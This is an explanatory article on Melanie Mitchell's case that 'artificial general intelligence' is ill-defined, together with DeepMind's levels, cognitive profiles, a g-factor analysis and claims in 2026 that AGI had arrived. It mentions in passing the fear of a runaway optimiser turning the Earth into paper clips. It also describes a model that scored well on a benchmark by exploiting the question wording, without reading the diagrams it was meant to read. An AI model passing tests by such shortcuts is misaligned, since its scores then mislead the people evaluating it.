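# Melanie Mitchell's argument that artificial general intelligence is ill-defined

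## The term AGI and Mitchell's case against it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to artificial intelligence with a breadth of ability comparable to a human's, unlike narrow AI, which performs one task or a limited set of tasks. Several of the largest AI companies give AGI as their goal, and governments plan around its arrival, yet the people who use the term disagree about what would count as AGI. Melanie Mitchell (2024), a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in a short *Science* essay, *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, that the term has no agreed meaning and that much speculation about AGI depends on a view of intelligence that researchers of human and animal minds do not share.

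### Where the term comes from

Before the term AGI existed, the founders of AI already wanted machines with general intelligence comparable to people's, and they expected to have them soon. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky told *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. He meant a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight.

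After decades of narrow systems, some computer scientists were unhappy by the late 1990s with what they saw as a narrowing of their field, typified by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Mitchell told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that this was why "AGI" became popular among them.

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is from 1997. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off a new arms race. The current use of the term has a separate origin. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel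 thought it too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book was published under that title in 2005.

Goertzel, the term's main promoter, never thought it was precise. He liked its echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, and kept it despite finding fault with all three words. He thought that "artificial" suggested a mere tool, that no real system would ever be totally general, and that nobody had a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" meant outside abstract mathematics.

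Mitchell quotes two definitions from companies that later adopted the term. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, describes it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

### Three charges

"Ill-defined" can mean several things, and the differences matter because each fault has its own remedy.

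People disagree about a word when they use it for different things, each of them clear. "Billion", for example, once meant a thousand million in American English and a million million in British English. Speakers can remove the disagreement by saying which meaning they intend. A word is vague when its border is unclear, as with "bald". Anyone who needs a sharper line can draw one, though it will be somewhat arbitrary. A word is incoherent when it names no single property. "Jade" covers two different minerals, and drawing its border more carefully will not make them one substance. Incoherence is the most serious problem of the three, because someone who hopes to discover the nature of jade, or to forecast when there will be more of it, has to start again with other words.

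Mitchell reports that others call the term AGI "vague and ill-defined", and that one prominent researcher thought people should be embarrassed to use it. She does not call the concept incoherent herself, but says that its meaning, and whether it is coherent, "are still under debate". Hanna and Bender (2025) go much further in *The Myth of AGI*. They call the term a "vague signifier" and contend that its definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people who offer them, a claim about motives that Mitchell does not make.

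### Wide use without an agreed meaning

Mitchell opens the essay by showing how widely the term AGI had spread by early 2024. It appeared in the mission statements of OpenAI and DeepMind, the British government's National AI Strategy and US government documents. Microsoft researchers had reported "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, and a central question in the suit was whether GPT-4 was an "AGI algorithm". Companies and governments, she writes, were making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would entail, while AI researchers hotly debated what it was.

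This is strong evidence of disagreement. Later work repeats the finding. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical study of how people define AGI, begins from the absence of an agreed definition, and *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes researchers as divided over what AGI is and over its goals and risks. Both works cite Mitchell, so they are not entirely independent. The definitions themselves are better evidence. A system that matched people at every cognitive task without surpassing them would meet Hassabis's definition but not OpenAI's, which requires it to outperform them. A system that surpassed people at most paid work, but could not do some mental tasks that nobody pays for, might meet OpenAI's definition but not his. Hanna and Bender note that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also pursues AGI, has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy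 definition". Science Friday, an American radio programme, introduced an interview with Mitchell by quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He had written that his company knew how to build AGI as "we've traditionally understood it", although there had never been one agreed understanding of the term.

The meaning of AGI has also changed over time. Early enthusiasts expected machines to do everything humans do. Researchers then learned that a program that wins at chess is far easier to build than a robot that folds laundry or fixes plumbing, and, in Mitchell's account, the definition of AGI narrowed to "cognitive tasks", those that need no physical action. She thinks the word "most" in OpenAI's definition also serves to exclude physical work. That is her interpretation, since OpenAI's wording doesn't state this exclusion, but Hassabis's "cognitive" clearly does exclude physical work.

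Scientists often restrict a term once they learn more, so a narrower definition is not a fault in itself. But the new boundary is unclear, which supports the charge of vagueness. Of Minsky's five examples, reading Shakespeare and telling a joke are cognitive tasks and greasing a car is not. Office politics is harder to classify because it is mostly talk, but much of the skill lies in being physically present. Researchers have proposed graded definitions, such as Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* in 2023, to deal with unclear boundaries like this.

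While the range of tasks narrowed, the required level of performance seems to have risen. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence, an AI that outperforms all humans across a wide range of tasks. He said others mean something else, such as consciousness.

### Intelligence as a sum of rewards

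Mitchell next examines the word "intelligence". AI researchers, she writes, often picture a single agent that optimises for a reward or a goal. This view fits how they build systems. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo to win the game, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict the next word. The view also underlies the fear of a machine that improves itself without limit or turns the Earth into paper clips. As an example of it, she quotes "one influential paper", which defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

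The paper is by the same Shane Legg who suggested the name AGI, with Marcus Hutter, and its authors did not stop at words. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn the phrase into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins money for a correct guess. With fair coins it should always guess one, but a good agent will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess. An environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. The intelligence of an agent π is then

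Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of that environment, its Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for most. The reason for the weighting is Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter hold that an intelligent agent prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits its observations, and they want a measure that on average rewards it for doing so.

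Suppose that only two environments existed, one with K = 2, where the agent expects a reward of 0.8, and one with K = 5, where it expects 0.4. The weights are 1/4 and 1/32, so the agent's intelligence is 0.2 + 0.0125 = 0.2125. Doubling its reward in the complex environment to 0.8 would add only 0.0125, as much as raising its reward in the simple one from 0.8 to 0.85. Deep Blue scores very low for the same reason. It excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others, and Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

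An exact definition of general intelligence has existed since 2007, but it depends on K, which no program can compute. Legg and Hutter state that they offer a definition and "not a practical test", and Legg and Veness (2011) confirm in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter have a fair defence. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. It would be a mistake to redefine randomness as whatever passes the available tests.

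A less obvious difficulty is that K depends on the computer that runs the descriptions. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the computer adds at most a constant number of bits, and that this number is small for any reasonable machine. But a few bits can change which agent scores higher. Suppose a second agent earns 0.4 in the first toy environment and 0.8 in the second. It scores 0.125, well below its rival's 0.2125. If another computer described the second environment in two bits and the first in five, the agents would swap scores.

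The more serious gap is between the formula and the term "AGI". OpenAI and Hassabis describe AGI by comparison with human performance, whereas the formula gives only a score, with no human benchmark or threshold. Legg and Hutter do not know how high a person would score, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might do about as well, since so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. The measure is also not generally accepted as an account of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, on which the weights depend. The formula does count against the strongest version of the incoherence charge, that "general intelligence" cannot be given any exact meaning. But it leaves open whether "AGI", as companies and governments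 use the term, has a coherent meaning.

### The view from cognitive science

Mitchell contrasts this picture with the views of people who study biological minds. She concedes that cognitive science also has no rigorous definition of general intelligence and no consensus on how far humans possess it. Still, she believes most cognitive scientists would agree that intelligence is a complex integration of general and specialised capabilities, mostly adapted to a particular evolutionary niche, rather than a quantity that one can measure on a single scale and dial up or down. Many also doubt that anyone can separate the "cognitive" part of intelligence from the rest and capture it in a machine without a body. Human intelligence draws on physical and emotional experience and relies heavily on social and cultural life. A person's success probably owes more to understanding, working with and learning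 from other people than to individual "optimization power".

These points support the charge of incoherence more strongly than any of her others. If intelligence is a collection of capacities that evolution happened to combine in one species, then "human-level" does not refer to a single level. A machine might exceed people in one capacity, match them in another and lack a third, and beyond those comparisons there would be no fact about whether it had reached general intelligence.

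The evidence for this step is weaker than the evidence of disagreement. Mitchell cites no survey of what most cognitive scientists would accept, and some research in psychology gives some support to the opposite view. Legg and Hutter review that research and report that standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing, that scores are stable over a person's life and that they predict academic success. These findings don't refute Mitchell because, as Legg and Hutter also observe, an IQ score only compares a person with other people. A factor that distinguishes one human from another need not rank humans, dogs and language models. Still, the idea of a single scale has serious defenders outside AI.

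Mitchell's argument from the body is also less firm than a quick reading of the essay suggests. In an interview with Riley (2026), published as *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she called herself "agnostic" on whether intelligence requires a body, though she thought that having one makes learning more efficient. She put more weight on society, saying that humans are in many cases not that general and that what generality they have comes more from their social embedding than from their individual intelligence. This may be a stronger objection to the term than the argument from the body. If human generality comes largely from the group, "comparable to a human" could mean comparable to one person or to a person with colleagues, schools and libraries. A language model trained on much of what people have written fits neither comparison well.

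### Failed intuitions and a missing science

Mitchell argues that without a settled theory, claims about what AGI will be able to do rest mostly on intuition, and that intuition about intelligence has a poor record. Many AI pioneers thought that machines programmed with logic would capture the full range of human intelligence. Other scholars expected that a machine would need general human-level intelligence to beat people at chess, translate between languages or hold a conversation, "only to be proven wrong". Mitchell made a related argument earlier in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which describes four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts: that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, that what is easy for people is easy for machines, that a program has or a test measures the human ability it is named after, and that intelligence is all in the brain. She dates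 Simon's prediction there to 1960 rather than 1965.

Chess is a sound example because Deep Blue could do nothing else. Conversation is a less clear one. Chatbots disprove the old expectation that conversation requires general intelligence only if they lack it, which is the point in dispute. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing language models were already AGI, since they could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it leads to a broader capacity. On his view, the scholars who held the old expectation were right. Mitchell mentions the claim that AGI "is already here" in her first paragraph but never answers it. The poor record of intuition justifies distrust of confident forecasts, but it applies to sceptics' intuitions as well.

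She concludes that only long-term scientific investigation of general principles will settle "the meaning and consequences" of AGI, not debates in the media, lawsuits or speculation. She compares the situation to astrobiology, where scientists have to make predictions about life that nobody has seen and that may not exist. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view, as of August 2026, that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and could adapt the methods psychologists use on babies and animals.

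Two companies signing a contract can, however, stipulate what "AGI" means in it without any science. Science is needed to support a claim that all systems meeting the definition will share further properties, for example that a system able to do most office work will also be able to run a laboratory. Mitchell's case is strongest against claims of that sort.

### A reply from within AGI research

Two days after the essay appeared, Bowen Xu, a doctoral student at Temple University who works on AGI, published a Chinese translation with a reply. In *Response to “Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence”*, Xu (2024) concedes that the field still lacks a clear and serious definition, but denies that this makes the term wholly unclear. He explains that most AI researchers worked on systems for particular domains, and "general" described the opposite, a system whose purpose does not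 depend on the domain. He expects most AGI researchers to agree that AGI is not the same as superintelligence. He also rejects the picture of an agent with one fixed goal. As he understands the field's older literature, an AGI system learns many goals from its environment and pursues them with limited resources. Because these goals are learned and may conflict, he argues that the paper-clip story does not apply to such a system.

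Xu accepts that an individual's abilities depend on the body but sees no conflict between this and generality. A system may need specialised knowledge for each domain and still use one general mechanism to learn it. Researchers form the concept of intelligence by abstracting from humans, animals, groups and perhaps aliens, deliberately leaving out biological detail.

This is a good answer to the claim that AGI refers to nothing in particular. The contrast between a system built for one domain and a system that can learn new ones is real, and it was there from the start. Xu's point about learning also shows how specialised human skills could coexist with a general capacity, which Mitchell's phrase "complex integration" does not exclude. The reply is weaker on two other points. Xu overstates Mitchell's position by having her conclude that machines cannot have intelligence, whereas she reported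 that many researchers doubt whether a *disembodied* machine could capture it. The term also remains vague, because independence of domain comes in degrees and Xu does not settle how many new domains a system must master, or how well.

Xu agreed with Mitchell that the field needs a theory, and in April 2024 he offered his own definition in an attempt to establish a consensus. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) describes general intelligence as adaptation to open environments, according to certain principles, with limited resources. Xu places "the controversial part" within those principles, which different researchers may describe from different perspectives, so his definition shifts the dispute to the principles without resolving it. It also omits the comparison with humans and the economic value on which OpenAI relies, so a system could meet it and still be useless for most paid work.

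## How Google DeepMind defines AGI by performance, and Mitchell's objection

Four months before Mitchell's essay appeared, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed defining AGI by measurement. One of them was Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI two decades earlier. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) starts from the problem Mitchell describes, that AGI has many definitions and no shared way to test a system against them. The researchers wanted an operational definition, one that specifies what to measure and what result counts. They presented the paper at a major machine-learning conference in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. Mitchell's essay does not discuss it.

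### Six principles and five levels

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. The most relevant to the dispute with Mitchell is "capabilities, not processes". A definition should cover what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine needs neither consciousness nor humanlike thinking to qualify. They also require both generality and performance. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had claimed that the language models of 2023 were already AGI. Morris and colleagues reply that a chatbot that will attempt any subject but often gets the answer wrong is general but does not perform well enough.

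Google DeepMind's definition covers cognitive and "metacognitive" tasks. It requires metacognitive skills, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask for help, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use. It does not require physical skill, though such skill makes a system more general. A system qualifies if it is capable of the tasks, even if law or custom prevents its use. Tests should have "ecological validity", meaning that they resemble tasks people value in real life, even where an artificial test is easier to score. The sixth principle is to define stages on the way to AGI rather than a single endpoint, as engineers do for self-driving cars.

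The stages combine performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). The ratings of particular systems date from 2023 and are approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
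| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

This scheme is a sensible way to resolve disagreements about AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's notion of AGI at the Emerging level, Legg's own at Competent and OpenAI's at Virtuoso. Someone who thinks AGI exists and someone who denies it may then both be right if they mean different levels.

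Above the Emerging level, the percentiles compare a system only with "skilled adults", meaning people who have the skill in question, so its English prose is measured against that of literate, fluent adults. If the tasks include translating Japanese, reading tax law and writing software, hardly anyone reaches the median of skilled people on most of them. A Competent AGI would therefore match specialists in many fields, each at their own work, which is much more than "comparable to a human" suggests.

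### What share of which tasks?

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is unfinished. They offer no benchmark (a fixed set of test items for scoring AI systems), and they leave open which tasks one should include, what share of them a system must master and whether some should be compulsory. They also describe this share in different ways. To earn a rating, a system must reach the stated performance on "most" cognitive tasks, and passing "the majority" of a future benchmark would be enough for practical purposes. Yet they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100.

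The rating depends heavily on what share of tasks counts as "most". Suppose a hypothetical system does at least as well as an unskilled person on 90 of 100 tasks, and reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 85, the 90th on 60 and the 99th on 30. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means at least 80 per cent, the system is a Competent AGI. If it means at least 90 per cent, the system is only an Emerging AGI, the same rating that ChatGPT received in 2023.

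A system's rating also depends on which tasks are on the list. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. Suppose a system must reach the 50th percentile on 80 per cent of tasks to count as Competent, and it does so on 85 out of 100. If testers add ten tasks and the system fails them all, its score falls to 85 out of 110, or 77 per cent, and it drops from Competent to Emerging although the system itself hasn't changed.

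The objection that the definition is vague therefore still holds. The doubtful cases of "bald" are close to the border, but a single system can fall into any of three of DeepMind's five levels. Choosing a number and a list would still remove the vagueness.

### Ten faculties and an ordinary adult

More than two years later, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that there was "no clear framework for measuring progress" toward AGI. This group, also at Google DeepMind, again included Morris and Legg. They replaced an open list of tasks with ten faculties from psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

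In their protocol, testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the answers aren't in any model's training data, and an outside party should check them. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, and the ten results form its "cognitive profile".

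Burnell and colleagues propose replacing the sample of skilled adults with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. This can change a score greatly. If 5 per cent of such adults can write software, a system that programs as well as the median programmer is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults but outperforms about 97 per cent of the new sample.

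Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark for AGI. They expect a system above the median on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations, but even one at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions. They say more firmly that a system that lags behind people in any one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence. Google DeepMind researchers have since used a similarly demanding definition in the essay that launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for debate about AGI with Legg as one of its directors. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, that the essay defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This is much stricter than the 2023 definition, which said "most" rather than "all".

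Burnell and colleagues profiled only hypothetical systems because they judged that existing tests had too many gaps to profile a real one. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five least-covered faculties. The track prizes went to tests of single faculties, such as the test of executive functions that zxsimon describes building in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a full profile of any real model.

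A profile is useful because current systems are so uneven. Models perform like experts on some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy, which researchers call "jaggedness". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of it. The index is calculated by expressing each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, capping the extremes, and taking the spread of the results. In the paper's example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 above the average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scores 2.29 and 0.47 above the average on the same tasks, and the index falls to 0.91 because the weaker score improved more. The example only illustrates the method, since two tasks are too few to characterise a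 model. A low index does not indicate ability either, since a system that is equally bad at everything scores zero.

AI models still failed some easy tasks in late 2026. That November, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind test of 544 simple prompts, in groups of four variations on one question, such as counting blocks or reading a sign. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent for getting the answer right every time. How serious the remaining failures are depends on how often people get the same questions wrong.

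### The tyranny of tasks

In an interview that Quanta Magazine published in August 2026, Mitchell made an objection that applies to any scheme that builds intelligence out of task scores. She spoke of the "tyranny of tasks", a phrase she credits to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. She said AI researchers divide the world into tasks and define what a system can do by its benchmark results. A job, she argued, is more than "one independent task after another", and she called it almost a fallacy to infer that a system that can do the tasks can do the job. People make this inference when they tell lawyers to fear for their jobs because a model did well on the bar exam.

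Mitchell's example is radiology. She recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said nobody should train as a radiologist because AI would take all the jobs within five years. Ten years later, AI systems beat doctors on the benchmarks, but there is a shortage of radiologists.

The example is a strong argument against predicting a profession's future from one test, but a weaker one against the levels. Reading scans is one task, so a program that excels at it is a narrow system in the 2023 scheme too. Regulation or rising demand for scans might also contribute to a shortage of radiologists, and Morris and colleagues separated potential from deployment to keep such factors out of the definition. Mitchell's better point is that a system might pass every separate test of a radiologist's skills and still not know which of them a puzzling case calls for. Testers could treat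 a whole working week as a single task, and Morris and colleagues do want open-ended, interactive tasks in a benchmark, though they concede that these are hard to score. Finding the 50th percentile of skilled adults would also take far more work for a week-long task than for a set of scans.

Mitchell also objects that benchmarks can reward performance without competence. A student who has memorised a textbook solution can reproduce it but fails when the teacher alters the problem. She described an AI system that did well at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. When researchers withheld the diagrams as a control, it still did well because it could get the answers from the wording of the questions. She recommends running controls, varying the test items, looking closely at failures, and being wary of seeing a human mind in anything that writes fluent English.

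Morris and colleagues' principle of "capabilities, not processes" addresses the complaint that a machine reaches correct answers in an unhuman way, since they never asked it to do otherwise. But the system in Mitchell's example had not shown the capability in question, reading a diagram. The test did not measure the ability it was supposed to measure, which psychologists call a failure of construct validity. Burnell and colleagues list the same danger and, much like Mitchell, recommend private tests in varied formats. The two sides are closer on how to test a machine than the phrase "tyranny of tasks" suggests.

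Mitchell and Google DeepMind still disagree about what intelligence is. From 31 March to 2 April 2026, Mitchell and the neuroscientist John Krakauer convened researchers from psychology, neuroscience, philosophy and AI to examine companies' definitions of AGI, including whether those definitions were coherent. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), Mitchell says that cognitive scientists think of intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks", and Krakauer adds that art and science, which people pursue out of curiosity, are especially hard to reduce to tasks. The meeting supplies a little of the support that her 2024 essay lacked. Participants differed on some points but agreed that much talk of AGI relies on an idea of intelligence that is not necessarily central to research on human and animal minds, which is a much weaker claim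 than that the concept is incoherent.

### Human expertise as a store of responses

Mitchell has also argued that task scores miss the difference between having many capabilities and having intelligence. In a 2025 paper with John Krakauer and David Krakauer, a colleague at the Santa Fe Institute, she described intelligence as doing "more with less". Physicists, for instance, use one inverse square law for gravity, electrostatics and sound. The three argued that language models are more like "vast assemblages of diverse calculators".

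Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human intelligence would fail this standard. He cites classic experiments on analogy in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had already read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army and sending the parts along different roads. When the researchers presented the story as a memory test, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. In another of the experiments, the researchers told people to use the story as a hint, and everyone found the solution.

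Human experts are often inflexible too. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering a board when the pieces are placed at random. Neurologists do poorly on cardiac cases, and strong bridge players adapt less easily than weaker ones when the rules are changed arbitrarily. Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a large store of specialised responses, which looks flexible because the expert has met so many situations before. If that counts as intelligence in people, then to be consistent we must also count it in machines, and AGI could be an "archipelago of experts" with no unifying principle.

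This is a strong reply to the demand for "more with less", but it is less convincing as a full account of human generality. Most of Kilov's cases concern what people do with skills they already have, whereas people can also learn new ones, as a neurologist would by retraining in cardiology. A collection of skills that never grew would fail the metacognitive requirement of Morris and colleagues. Kilov accepts that people learn to apply abstract ideas in new fields, and says that they usually do so by acquiring more specialised knowledge, but the ability to acquire it may itself be general, as Xu argued. His view is also a problem for anyone who wants a sharp definition. If general intelligence is only a large enough collection of skills, the only questions left are how many skills and which ones, and Morris and colleagues left both open.

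### A general factor in AI test scores

Mitchell raised a related doubt in the Quanta interview. She asked whether machines surpassing people at mathematics would mean anything for other fields, or whether it would be like Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little elsewhere. One approach is to check whether AI systems that do well on one test also do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in people's scores on mental tests and attributed it to the general factor *g*.

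In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in AI. He collected the scores of 39 language models, released from 2019 to 2025, on 14 benchmarks, and 42 per cent of the possible scores were available. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82. For the 19 models with complete results on five tests (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science), he used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If the tests were unrelated, that sum would account for about a fifth of the variation. In this sample it accounted for 90 per cent, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in typical studies of people.

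Part of that figure arises because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77 per cent. It also fell between periods, from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77 per cent for those released in the following six months. He attributes this second drop to companies starting to specialise models for reasoning, coding and tool use. A separate analysis of four tests gives 64 per cent for the latest period.

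The evidence for a general factor is much stronger than the evidence that it has fallen. The first factor passed a significance test in every analysis where Krakauer could run one, and no second factor did. However, each of the two periods contains only seven models, and the 64 per cent is based on four. Correlations also weaken when scores crowd towards the top of a test, even if no model has specialised. After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer finds that the remaining correlations average −0.24, which he takes as further evidence of trade-offs between skills. But with five tests of nearly equal weight, the remainders must almost cancel out, so their average correlation would be near −0.25 whatever the models are like.

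The strong first factor is awkward for the charge of incoherence, because "generally more capable" describes a real difference among these models, at least across academic tests. As Krakauer points out, the factor need not reflect one underlying ability, since the models learn from overlapping data and their makers aim at the same benchmarks. He would rather drop the talk of general intelligence and count the dimensions along which systems differ. The method also detects only differences between models, which is a limitation that matters for AGI. If every model lacked a skill to the same degree, the correlations would not show it, so the general factor could be strong in a set of systems that all failed to count blocks.

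## The September 2026 claims that AGI had arrived

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary software through the screen, much as a person does. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he credited Astra and promised 400,000 more processors.

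Neither statement included a definition, test or threshold, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out a week after the release. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, added that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. It assessed Astra against tests proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950.

Brockman's other remarks were more tentative. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He told reporters that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). At the briefing, he left users to decide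 whether Astra qualified (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Together, these remarks mean that AGI's border is vague and that Astra is somewhere near it, which is a weaker claim than the headlines suggested.

Huang had already made the claim in March, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* He cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw then (TechSpot, 2026), so his grounds had changed by September. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, replied in September that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*). Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trains its models, which is a good reason to ask Huang for evidence but doesn't make him wrong.

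### One model, six definitions

Brockman and Huang gave no definition of AGI, so readers can only check Astra against other people's. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 essay, OpenAI's charter and Google DeepMind's levels each provide a standard, as does a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores models on ten mental abilities. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, chose ten difficult tasks for a bet.

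| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: can do an open-ended range of things without direct training | Language models of 2023 could already do this | Met years earlier |
| Chen and colleagues: flexible, general competence like an individual person's | Earlier models conversed like people and solved expert problems in several fields | Met by earlier models |
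| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Matched a professional on about 21 per cent of freelance projects | Not met |
| Morris and colleagues: at least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Many test scores, but no agreed set of tasks | Undecided |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100 per cent across ten abilities | No published score | Unknown |
| Marcus and Brundage: at least eight of ten tasks | No known success on any task as of September 2026 | Not met |

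### Standards that earlier models had met

Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of performance as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely put a sentence together. By this standard Astra cannot be the first AGI, because earlier models were already general and Astra is only more skilled. Agüera y Arcas accepts that human reasoning does not depend on language, since people can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. But he told Musser that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

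Chen and colleagues require more. They informally define an AGI as a system that can do nearly every cognitive task that humans can. They argue that it need not be free of error or master every subject, since no human meets those standards, and that it need not work like a human mind or surpass one. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes the three tiers of evidence that they use instead of a single test. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few humans have ever made. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models had already reached the first two tiers, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on weaker evidence. In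 a 2025 Turing test at Johnson's university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans.

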